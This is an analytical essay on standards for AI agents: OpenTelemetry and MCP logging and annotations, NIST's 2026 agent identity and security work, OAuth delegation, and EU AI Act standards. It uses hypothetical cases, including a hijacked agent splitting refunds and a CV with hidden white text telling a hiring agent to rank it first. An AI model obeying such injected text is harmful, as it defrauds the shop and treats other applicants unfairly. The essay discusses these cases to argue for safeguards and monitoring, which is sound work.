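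OpenTelemetry also has a rival format, OpenInference, which uses different names for the same kinds of step. Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) warns that a team with the wrong convention may lack the details it needs when an agent misbehaves. OpenTelemetry itself has separate conventions for Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS Bedrock, Azure and MCP. Honeycomb's documentation explains how to rename fields that do not fit before they reach its product. This renaming is routine, but someone has to do it for every source of records and repeat it when the names change.

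### What an investigator could not reconstruct

Suppose an auditor asks a month later why $900 left the shop's account in two payments. If the shop recorded only the required and recommended fields, the auditor can see that the refund tool ran twice in one conversation, but not the amounts, the order or the customer's request.

If the shop had switched on every opt-in field, the auditor could read the messages and find the two sums. But no field for agent spans records the spending rule in force that day, the result of checking it, or the clerk who approved the payment. In the LangChain case described earlier, where the software can pay a refund that a clerk has rejected, the trace would show the tool running normally, with no standard place to record the rejection. The shop could add its own fields, but another company's software could not interpret them.

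The trace also holds what the tool reported, which may differ from what the bank did. The record may also be incomplete, because many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. The conventions list fields that can help software decide which traces to keep. Sampling works well for finding slow pages but poorly for payments, because the missing trace may be the one in dispute.

The NSA's advice on MCP shows how much more a record meant as evidence would include. It recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, along with cryptographic hashes of the results where feasible. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and an auditor can use it to detect later changes if the hash itself is stored safely. A company can record all of this with OpenTelemetry's software, but the conventions do not require it. A company with legal logging duties,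 such as those in the EU AI Act, would have to work out for itself what else to record.

### What NIST heard about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which came from a centre within NIST and was published as NIST AI 800-4, is the best overview of this problem. It collects what practitioners and researchers find difficult about monitoring AI after release. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also started with 23 papers and expanded the set to 87 by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way.

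The lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools is one of the gaps that affect every kind of monitoring in the report. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others were unsure what to measure, which outside tools anyone had assessed, and what to do after a monitor flagged something odd. Each incident database applies its own criteria, and participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

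The report describes logs scattered across infrastructure that no single system controls. An agent's task may pass through a shop's server, a model provider and a payment company, each with its own logs. According to one paper the report cites, communication delays also make it impossible to capture the state of all the agents in a large system at the same instant. Identifiers that would let an investigator follow one agent across those logs are not yet standardised, though US work on agent identity has since begun to address this.

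This method is good for identifying problems but not for ranking them, because the participants were already interested in monitoring and the number of comments on a topic depends on what the organisers asked. Even so, operational monitoring, the category that includes scattered logs, drew a fairly small share of both the comments and the literature. The report has broader support for the lack of guidance as a problem than for the lack of a log format.

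Some findings also count against a single solution. Participants said that the right measurements depend heavily on the use, and one complained that the team couldn't build common monitoring software because metrics were built differently for each use. Fuller logs can also expose private information. When NIST (2026) released the report, it listed how monitoring relates to auditing as an open question, which is close to asking when a record made for engineers is good enough for an outsider.

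### Whether the format has to come first

Interoperability means that systems can exchange messages and interpret them in the same way. Wang's article divides it into two parts because TrueFoundry treats moving a record between systems and agreeing on what its fields mean as different problems. Neither part determines which actions are allowed or what evidence is enough. For example, a $450 refund requested by a hijacked agent can be a valid MCP call, and a complete OpenTelemetry trace of it can follow every convention.

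Defenders of the two projects can accept this and reply that a common format has to come first. Nobody can write a spending rule that works for every agent until gateways can identify a refund, or compare two companies' logs until the fields match. One of NIST's participants made a version of this argument in calling for a common layer across providers on which to build security and monitoring. If the argument is right, safeguards should appear on top of the format once enough people use it.

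MCP partly supports that prediction. TechTarget describes gateway products and open-source projects that add security features to MCP. The July revision should simplify these tools, because gateways can now route traffic by reading a header instead of inspecting message contents. The refund tool's author can also mark the amount to be copied into a header if it is a whole number, so an amount in cents works but one in decimal dollars may not. A gateway could then enforce the shop's $500 limit by reading only the header.

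Holding a call to ask a question also provides part of the "wait" answer that the shop's rule needs and basic Cedar lacks. Earlier revisions allowed this only over a connection that stayed open. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, said in the release announcement that the new method would let the company's tools ask for confirmation before creating a paid project or deleting data. The tool's owner controls this pause, so a developer can't accidentally remove it by forgetting to configure approvals in the agent's framework. But the client still supplies the answer, and the owner has to trust that a person gave it.

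Other parts of the shop's rule became no easier to apply. Tool names are unique only within one server, so a gateway that matches on the name alone may confuse two refund tools from different companies. The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, which helps companies spread traffic across many machines. But the two $450 refunds are still separate valid calls, and a gateway that totals refunds by session must now get the session's identity from somewhere else.

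Annotations are a harder test for the defenders, because they provide a common vocabulary for risk and had been available for almost a year when the maintainers reviewed them in March 2026. Many servers still had none, and clients differed in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults for unlabelled tools. The maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations in approval prompts. The closest working equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had enabled. Clients most often used annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, which helps only if the server's author was honest.

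The tools developers have built on OpenTelemetry focus even more on engineering. Honeycomb uses the span names to draw a timeline of an agent's work, and TrueFoundry's gateway exports traces in the common format. These products help a team find a slow or failing step. The recommended fields serve the same purpose, since they include token counts and model settings but no approvals. MCP's maintainers have now deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and suggest OpenTelemetry as one replacement. They have also documented how to pass a trace's identifier with a call. If the shop and the payment company both adopt this, an investigator could join their records of a refund, which would reduce some of the scattering that NIST describes.

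A common format seems useful for reusing a safeguard, but not necessary for having one. The shop could put its limit in the payment service tomorrow without either project. The NSA judged that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and late corrections are slow when millions of installations depend on the old behaviour and a removal takes a year's notice. Still, the login rules became much stricter after MCP was already popular. Nobody can say whether a stricter first version would have been safer or would have lost to a looser competitor.

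Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI staff on trust and sensitive data. According to the maintainers' post, developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed labels than MCP has. These differences help explain why agreement is slow. The maintainers advise developers to put real guarantees in network controls, sandboxes and other fixed rules. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, they suggest enforcing it elsewhere.

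## The United States' attempt to set agent standards

The maintainers of MCP and OpenTelemetry set the format of agents' messages and records, but they have no mandate to decide how much protection a shop or a bank should demand. In the United States, that job has fallen to NIST, a Commerce Department agency that publishes technical guidance but cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. In 2026, NIST asked companies what agents need, announced a standards programme and published guidance on parts of the problem.

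### From a request in January to a draft in November

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) requested information on agent security in January 2026, with responses due by 9 March. It asked about threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, limits on the environment an agent runs in, and what government and researchers should do next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, opened a parallel consultation on 5 February. The center hopes to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Some of the paper's questions were very basic, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company might identify one.

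On 17 February, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the reason: if people lack confidence in agents, and agents cannot work with other systems, the result may be "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative therefore addresses two of the three barriers at once, and it aims to spread the use of agents as well as to make them safer. It has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

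- On industry-led standards, NIST brings companies together, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.
- On open protocols, NIST looks for obstacles to making them work together, and the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source projects.
- On research, NIST studies how to identify and authenticate agents and develops security tests, partly for "consumer comparison".

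Those tests would come closest to what the shop owner lacks, which is a way to compare two vendors' agents before buying one.

In May, NIST published Riggs and colleagues' summary of the responses as NIST AI 800-5. On 14 May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on handling incidents that involve AI. The identity team published a blog post in August and a second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. On 9 November, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them (NIST, 2026), and is taking comments until 18 December.

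The November documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST wrote "artificial intelligence" in the spring. The new term does not refer to a more powerful kind of system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), for instance, traces the May workshop to the government's 2025 AI Action Plan and covers everyday malfunctions and misuse as well as attacks.

The draft taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of a system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also includes a new index of attacks on agents. If buyers and vendors used the same names for attacks, a buyer could ask exactly which ones a vendor had tested against. Shared names would not be enough to determine how many of those attacks an acceptable agent should withstand.

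A parallel NIST project is more likely to produce requirements. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for a particular situation. For example, the catalogue already calls for giving each user the least access needed, and an overlay for agents could specify what that means when the user is a program that chooses its own next step. IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, wrote after the April deadline for comments on identity that NIST is preparing overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and systems of several agents. It described the overlays as discussion drafts and expected full publication in late 2026 to 2027. Companies can already use the drafts to look for gaps in their controls, but a draft is a weak basis for a contract.

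### What respondents agreed on

Riggs and colleagues report the view that security concerns hold back adoption. They also report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents asked the government to promote standards, provide implementation guidance and help with sharing information.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviews the more than 80 substantive submissions and identifies who held which view. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the telecoms association USTelecom and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, all held this view. Trade associations wanted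 voluntary guidance that didn't prescribe particular designs.

Practical advantages and company interests may both explain the choice to extend existing standards. Security departments already know the catalogue, auditors already check against it, and much of what protects an agent is ordinary access control. Extending it also suits companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which paid for compliance with the old frameworks long ago and would rather add to them than start again alongside new competitors.

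These respondents chose to answer, and many sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Okta, which sells login systems, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposes a naming service for agents anchored in domain names. Elastic, whose products include security monitoring, proposes a monitoring centre that watches agents' behaviour and isolates suspicious ones. Docusign warns of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. Each company may well be right about its own speciality. But if many identity vendors recommend identity products, NIST can learn little from the number of recommendations about whether identity matters more than, say, sandboxes.

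The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the leading models, argued along with Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. The Forum's submission deserves more weight because it runs against its members' interests. Their models would be easier to sell if training alone were a sufficient safeguard.

The agreement that security concerns hold back adoption is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who answer a request about agent security are likely to think security is important, and NIST had asked them about barriers. The answers do not show how many companies delayed an agent, or for how long. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, described companies and customers as "rapidly deploying agents" and putting features and immediate value ahead of security. Adoption may be stalled at some companies and growing unchecked at others,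 but neither the summary nor the post shows how common each is.

The consultation did find a gap in the older frameworks. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal rules and guidance on security incidents do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A security team might not treat the agent that deleted too many emails as an incident, because nobody broke in. The report on the May workshop covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions, and lists updating NIST's incident guidance among the areas for future work.

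### Maria, two agents and a bank

Identity is the clearest example of how far existing standards reach. Suppose Maria, the shop's bookkeeper, tells a bookkeeping agent to pay a supplier $450 for replacement kettles. The agent has no connection to the bank, so it uses a payment agent that another company runs, and the payment agent asks the bank to move the money.

The quickest way to arrange this is for Maria to give the first agent her banking password, which it passes to the second. NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their credentials. The bank then sees only a login by Maria. If the payment agent sends $4,500, Maria will deny sending it, but the bank's log will record the payment as hers. Sharing the password destroys the evidence banks need to stop whoever took an action from plausibly denying it later, a protection security engineers call non-repudiation.

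Many developers instead use an API key, a long string that a program presents when it calls a service. The agents then don't need Maria's password, but a static key does not prove who is using it and often gives access to everything the service offers. NIST adds that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A better arrangement gives each agent an identity of its own and lends it a small part of Maria's authority for a short time. OAuth, the system on which MCP's login framework builds, does this with tokens, which are digital passes that an authorisation server issues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension called token exchange in 2020, as RFC 8693. For Maria's payment it could work as follows:

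1. Maria logs in and approves the payment. The authorisation server gives the bookkeeping agent a token that names her.
2. The bookkeeping agent sends this token back to the server along with proof of its own identity. It receives a new token that names Maria as the person represented and the agent as the one acting.
3. The payment agent repeats the exchange with the new token and its own proof of identity. The server now lists the payment agent as the one acting and moves the bookkeeping agent down a level.
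4. The payment agent presents the result to the bank, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for this bank.

The final token might contain these fields, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Maria | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `aud` | the bank | The service that should accept the token |
| `exp` | 14:10 today | The time after which the token is worthless |
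| `act` | payment agent | The party acting now |
| `act` inside `act` | bookkeeping agent | The party that acted before |

RFC 8693 calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the token names only Maria and not the agents. The specification allows both, so a bank that wants to know whether software is acting for Maria has to require delegation.

### Where the existing standards stop

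Even this token does not answer all of the bank's questions.

| What the bank needs to know | What helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caller the payment agent, or a thief with a copy of its token? | Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key that the agent holds | Whether the agent, the server and the bank all support it |
| Is the caller acting for Maria? | Token exchange | Whether the bank trusts the server that vouches for her |
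| Did she allow $450 to this supplier? | Rich Authorization Requests, which let a permission include details such as an amount and a payee | How different companies describe the same payment, and who counts repeats |
| Did her limit survive the hand-off to the payment agent? | Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development | How to carry the limit from one company to another |
| Is her permission still valid? | A short expiry time | How to cancel a token that is already in use |

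The hand-off between the agents is the weakest point. Under RFC 8693, a service must decide whether to allow a call based on the person represented and the current actor, while earlier actors are listed for information only. The bank can see that a bookkeeping agent was involved, but it is not supposed to refuse the payment for that reason. It also has no signature from that agent, so it must trust the server's record of the chain. The specification does not require each new token to carry less authority than the last, so a carelessly configured server could give the payment agent more authority than its task needs.

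WorkOS, which sells login software, reads NIST's concept paper the same way. WorkOS says OAuth can manage one hand-off, but a chain in which one agent starts a second that calls a third is an open question, and companies that depend on such chains should "expect to pioneer". The consultancy Infosys adds in *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* that the mechanics change when delegation crosses between organisations. Inside the shop, a single server can recognise every agent. The payment agent belongs to another company, so either the shop's server has to recognise an outside agent or the bank has to trust several servers.

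NIST's identity project starts with the easier half of the problem, managing a company's own agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's account of the concept paper, explains that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. This is a reasonable start because a company can register its own agents right away. But the payment agent comes from outside the bank, so the current version does not aim to cover the bank's case.

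It becomes even harder if Maria is a private customer paying her own bills. NIST concedes that a company has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell the agent from a human, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

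Two failures could also happen under a perfect identity system. Suppose the token allows a payment of $450 and remains valid for ten minutes. If the agent presents it twice, the bank will pay $900 unless it records that the token has been used. This is the same problem as the split refund. In the second failure, an attacker hides a new account number in the supplier's invoice. If Maria's permission names the supplier but not the account, the agent can send her money to the attacker with a valid token, an accurate record of who acted for whom and her consent. Identity standards help establish afterwards what happened and who has to put it right. To prevent the theft, somebody has to put the account number in the permission or check it against a list.

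### NIST's principles and the rival designs

In August, NIST said its next post would set out principles for lasting identity design, and it published them two months later. The August post already contains a lot of practical advice.

Much of that advice concerns credentials. Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should work only for the service that needs them and expire quickly, because many agents exist only for the length of a task. NIST considers this possible with current technology. It points to OAuth and to SPIFFE, an open standard that lets a running program prove its identity without a stored password. The post also mentioned draft guidance on protecting tokens. In September, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency finalised guidance on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens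 in federal cloud systems, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

Agents should receive narrow permissions, which should shrink as one agent delegates to another. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, so a company also has to clean up its existing credentials.

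NIST recommends a hardened environment or a sandbox for agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account. Such an agent can do anything the employee can, and the logs may not show which of them did it. NIST also advises companies to use human approval sparingly, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. It warns about MCP's feature for pausing a call to ask the user a question, because a useful request to confirm a refund and a dangerous request for a password can arrive through the same channel.

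NIST's post presents most of these problems as old ones that identity specialists have worked on for decades. That supports the respondents who wanted to extend existing frameworks, at least for agents inside one company.

Vendors agree that agents need identities but disagree about what kind. SpruceID, which develops digital identity software, argues that the usual OAuth flows will not scale because they depend on a human approving each interaction. It would give each agent a lasting identity, tied to its hardware, software and owner, and issue short-lived permissions for each task. In Maria's case, the payment agent would keep one identity for years and receive a new permission for each invoice. The bank could then build up a history with that agent, much as it does with a customer. A short-lived identity would be less useful to a thief, but the bank would have less history with the agent.

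An IETF draft called AIMS combines several existing parts. SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?* describes an eight-layer model. The lowest layer is an identifier that stays the same for the lifetime of the agent's identity. This identifier can come from SPIFFE or from WIMSE, a newer effort to identify software across several systems. An earlier version had nine layers, so a company that had built to it would already need to change its system.

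Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to verify agents that make payments, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. GoDaddy's proposal would tie an agent to a domain name, so the bank could identify the company behind the agent but not what Maria had allowed it to do. In September 2026, Okta presented an alliance of technology vendors around a shared architecture and controls (Gayton, 2026, *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance*). Such shared designs can reduce fragmentation among the members but still leave customers to choose between alliances.

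There is some evidence that unsettled standards delay safeguards. Forrester's *Identiverse 2026 Recap*, a report from an identity conference, describes the relevant standards as unfinished or less than a year old. It finds "anecdotally" that organisations are waiting for agent security standards to mature and gain commercial support before implementing them fully. This illustrates the second barrier more clearly than anything in the NIST summary, because these companies want a safeguard but are putting it off since they may have to replace it. The finding is still an impression from conversations at one event. The government has a similar problem. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies do not yet have a unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

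### Who gains from an early standard

If everyone is waiting, NIST could end the wait by choosing a design. Wallsten and Lam explain that this choice would also affect competition, because several companies want their own approach to agent identity to become the foundation. Every other firm would have to build against the approach NIST adopts, giving the company behind it a lasting advantage. Companies with worse designs would lose out, and so might some with better designs that arrived a year later.

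Small developers have a separate complaint, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If meeting a standard cost $200,000 for documents, tests and software changes, a company with annual revenue of $1 million would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $1 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the capacity of a giant cloud company. Wallsten and Lam found that ACT was the only respondent to raise the effect on competition directly. The lack of other comments on competition is another result of who responded, since a two-person company has little time to write to NIST.

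Trade associations want voluntary guidance partly to avoid such burdens, but a voluntary standard can become hard to refuse. According to Wallsten and Lam, a government department may write the standard into its purchasing requirements, an insurer may ask about it before covering a company, and a court may treat it as the measure of reasonable care after an accident. For example, the payment agent might lose Maria's $450, and her employer might sue the company that runs it. If NIST had published guidance on short-lived tokens and the company had used a permanent key, its lawyers would have to explain why, even though no law prohibited permanent keys.

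IDMWORKS expects NIST's control overlays to "translate directly into required controls" for organisations that work under federal security rules or frameworks aligned with SP 800-53. If a software company sells to a federal agency, its contract would then require the controls, even if NIST had called them voluntary.

The strength of this objection depends on what NIST standardises. Wallsten and Lam themselves doubt that one firm could currently capture the process, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry and no part is concentrated enough to dictate the framework. The standards NIST has pointed to so far also reduce the risk, because anyone can implement OAuth or SPIFFE and neither belongs to a single vendor, as a proprietary agent registry would. Even so, an open specification favours firms that already sell products based on it. It also does not remove the cost of running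 an authorisation server, which a small company will probably rent from one of those firms.

Delay also causes problems, and these too affect some groups more than others. Developers are choosing now how their agents log in, and somebody will later have to find and replace each permanent key they build into a product. MCP's maintainers have already had to make late repairs of this kind to its login rules. A small shop depends more on a public baseline than a large bank does, because it cannot set its own conditions for the agents that call it. Without a baseline, a large vendor's design may become the default anyway, with no comment period and no obligation to listen to small developers.

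NIST can act on much of this without favouring any company's design. It could specify what a bank must be able to verify (the caller, the person represented, the limits on the payment, and whether the permission is still valid) and let companies choose how to prove it. A test could present the bank with a stolen token, an expired one, a payment of $451 and a second payment of $450, and any design that refused all four would pass. The test would be useful even to a buyer who has never heard of OAuth. However, two products could both pass and still be unable to work together, so Maria's bank might accept one company's payment agent and reject another's.

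The burden on small developers is easier to reduce than the winner's advantage. Small developers need working code more than another document, and both the planned identity demonstration and the National Science Foundation's support for open-source projects could provide some. NIST also observes that for consumers the "secure path" has to be the "easy path", because otherwise people will keep sharing their passwords. The same probably applies to small developers on tight deadlines.

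## The EU AI Act and its late technical standards

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, unlike NIST's guidance, which is voluntary. The EU set the duties first and left the technical detail for later, and most of that detail is still unfinished. The regulation, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for a small company, whichever is lower).

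### From a legal duty to a technical specification

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure or test. According to the *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply the missing detail. Experts from industry, academia and civil society write them in CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, while Commission officials observe. After the bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If it complies, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect as a harmonised standard.

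Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an inspector who doubts the logs of a provider that followed a logging standard has to show that they fall short. The European Commission noted in its 2025 request that the presumption extends only to requirements the standard covers, so following a logging standard creates no presumption about accuracy.

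Following a standard is voluntary. A provider that doesn't use one has to describe in its technical documentation how it meets each requirement, and defend its solution if an authority asks. The provider of a hiring system also carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a product meets the requirements. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A hiring agent can therefore go on the market before a standard exists. The provider signs a declaration based on its own reading of words such as "appropriate", and a buyer can't easily compare that declaration with a competitor's.

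### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the online shop advertises a warehouse job and receives 400 applications. It uses an agent from a software company to read each one, look up the applicant's public professional profile and score the applicant against the job description. The agent proposes a shortlist of ten and drafts rejections for the other 390. A recruiter can change the list before the emails go out. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

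The agent is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The recruiter's involvement does not change that. An example on the European Commission's help site classifies a similar ranking tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can override it. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people.

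The Commission's guidance addresses agents only on the question of which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The draft classifies several agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose the same way as a single system. The software company could not avoid its duties by splitting the reading, scoring and emailing among three agents.

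General-purpose agents can also be high-risk. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if advertisements showed the agent doing it, for example by ranking job candidates. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and do not explain how to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission plans separate guidelines on those duties and on how companies along the supply chain share responsibility.

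### What four duties mean for the agent

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. For a program that only scores CVs, the provider can start from the inputs and outputs and check, for instance, whether career breaks lower women's scores. An agent can also take steps that nobody specified. For example, it might search for an applicant's name, find a news story about a convicted criminal with the same name and mark the applicant down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this open-endedness among five features that distinguish agents from conventional machine learning.

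The provider can remove web search so that it has fewer risks to list, but there is not yet a harmonised standard for judging when the list is long enough. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is still a draft and went to national members for comment in May.

**Logging.** Under Article 12, the system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works after release. For the scoring program, a record might contain a CV, a score and a version number. For the agent, a useful record would also include each tool call, the text of each web page as the agent read it, and the recruiter's changes. If a rejected applicant complains months later and the page about the namesake has changed, the shop could not explain the rejection from the score alone. But such a log would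 also hold personal data about 400 people, most of whom the shop will never meet. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message text optional, so following them does not determine how much to log.

The logging standard is late even by the standards bodies' own schedule. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft was due to open for comments in February 2025 but opened on 28 May 2026. Publication is scheduled for 30 May 2027.

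Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. With an agent, it matters which actions people oversee and when. If an agent shortlists ten of 400 job applications, the recruiter will probably read those ten carefully, but the people with most to lose are among the other 390. Checking those applications would take 19.5 hours at three minutes each. Being able to stop the agent is also of little use after the rejections have gone out.

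Syed and colleagues associate keeping a person in the loop with automation bias and fatigue from too many approvals. Research on coding agents offers some answers about how well people review an agent's requests in practice. A standard could make the oversight duty something a buyer can check, for example by requiring the recruiter to review a random sample of rejections before any go out. The human oversight standard was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

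**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. But the provider has no set of correct answers for "the best candidate" to measure the agent against. It could measure how often the agent agrees with human recruiters, but this would reward the agent for copying their prejudices. It could instead measure how often the agent extracts facts correctly from a CV, but this would miss a rejection sent to the wrong person. The Luxembourg overview lists a European draft on measuring accuracy, but it covers computer vision. An international draft on natural language processing, also in the overview, is closer to what this agent does.

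An applicant could also attack the agent by adding a line in white text to a CV, telling the agent to rank it first. This is a prompt injection that the recruiter cannot see. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit such weaknesses, but does not specify how many doctored CVs may succeed. The cybersecurity standard that could set such a limit was still a draft in mid-2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, provides a partial alternative. A system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The provider would still have to meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

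The one finished standard, EN 18286, covers none of these four articles. It covers quality management under Article 17, meaning the provider's procedures, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It gives providers a recognised way to organise this work, which the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not do under the Act because its goals and definitions differ. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but for the shop it is evidence more about the software company than about the agent, because a provider could follow it conscientiously and still sell an agent that white text can fool.

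### How the deadlines moved

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After a missed deadline, the Commission extends it to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC decide to shorten their procedure |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for hiring systems |
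| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for hiring and the other uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The early dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. At that point, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the others were still in development. As of December 2026, providers of hiring systems have one year left. Unless the standards bodies have moved very quickly since October, these providers still have no harmonised standard for any of the four duties.

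The European Union postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards, but also to late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. "Common specifications", which the Commission may write itself if standards are missing, were late as well. The preamble does not explain why the drafting took so long. The law firm CMS describes a tension between speed and consensus, which is hard to avoid when a committee must agree on a text with legal weight.

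In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to develop the standards faster. They can publish a draft without a final vote if national members support it at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will then address the comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain flaws that members have already pointed out, and providers who built to it would later have to adapt. CMS reports that several committee members warned of "serious unintended consequences". On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's independent watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

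Even the new timetable is tight. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the standard became applicable about three months later, after the Commission published its reference. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to publish its reference, providers will have roughly three months to adapt their logs before the duties begin. The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, unless legislators postpone them again.

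### Whether providers had to wait

One possible reason for postponing the requirements is that providers cannot build to a standard that has not been written. Suppose the software company records every tool call but not the web pages the agent read, and the standard later requires those pages. The company would have to change its product, storage and privacy documents, while a competitor that waited would build only once. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason, that companies should have the standards and guidance before the requirements apply.

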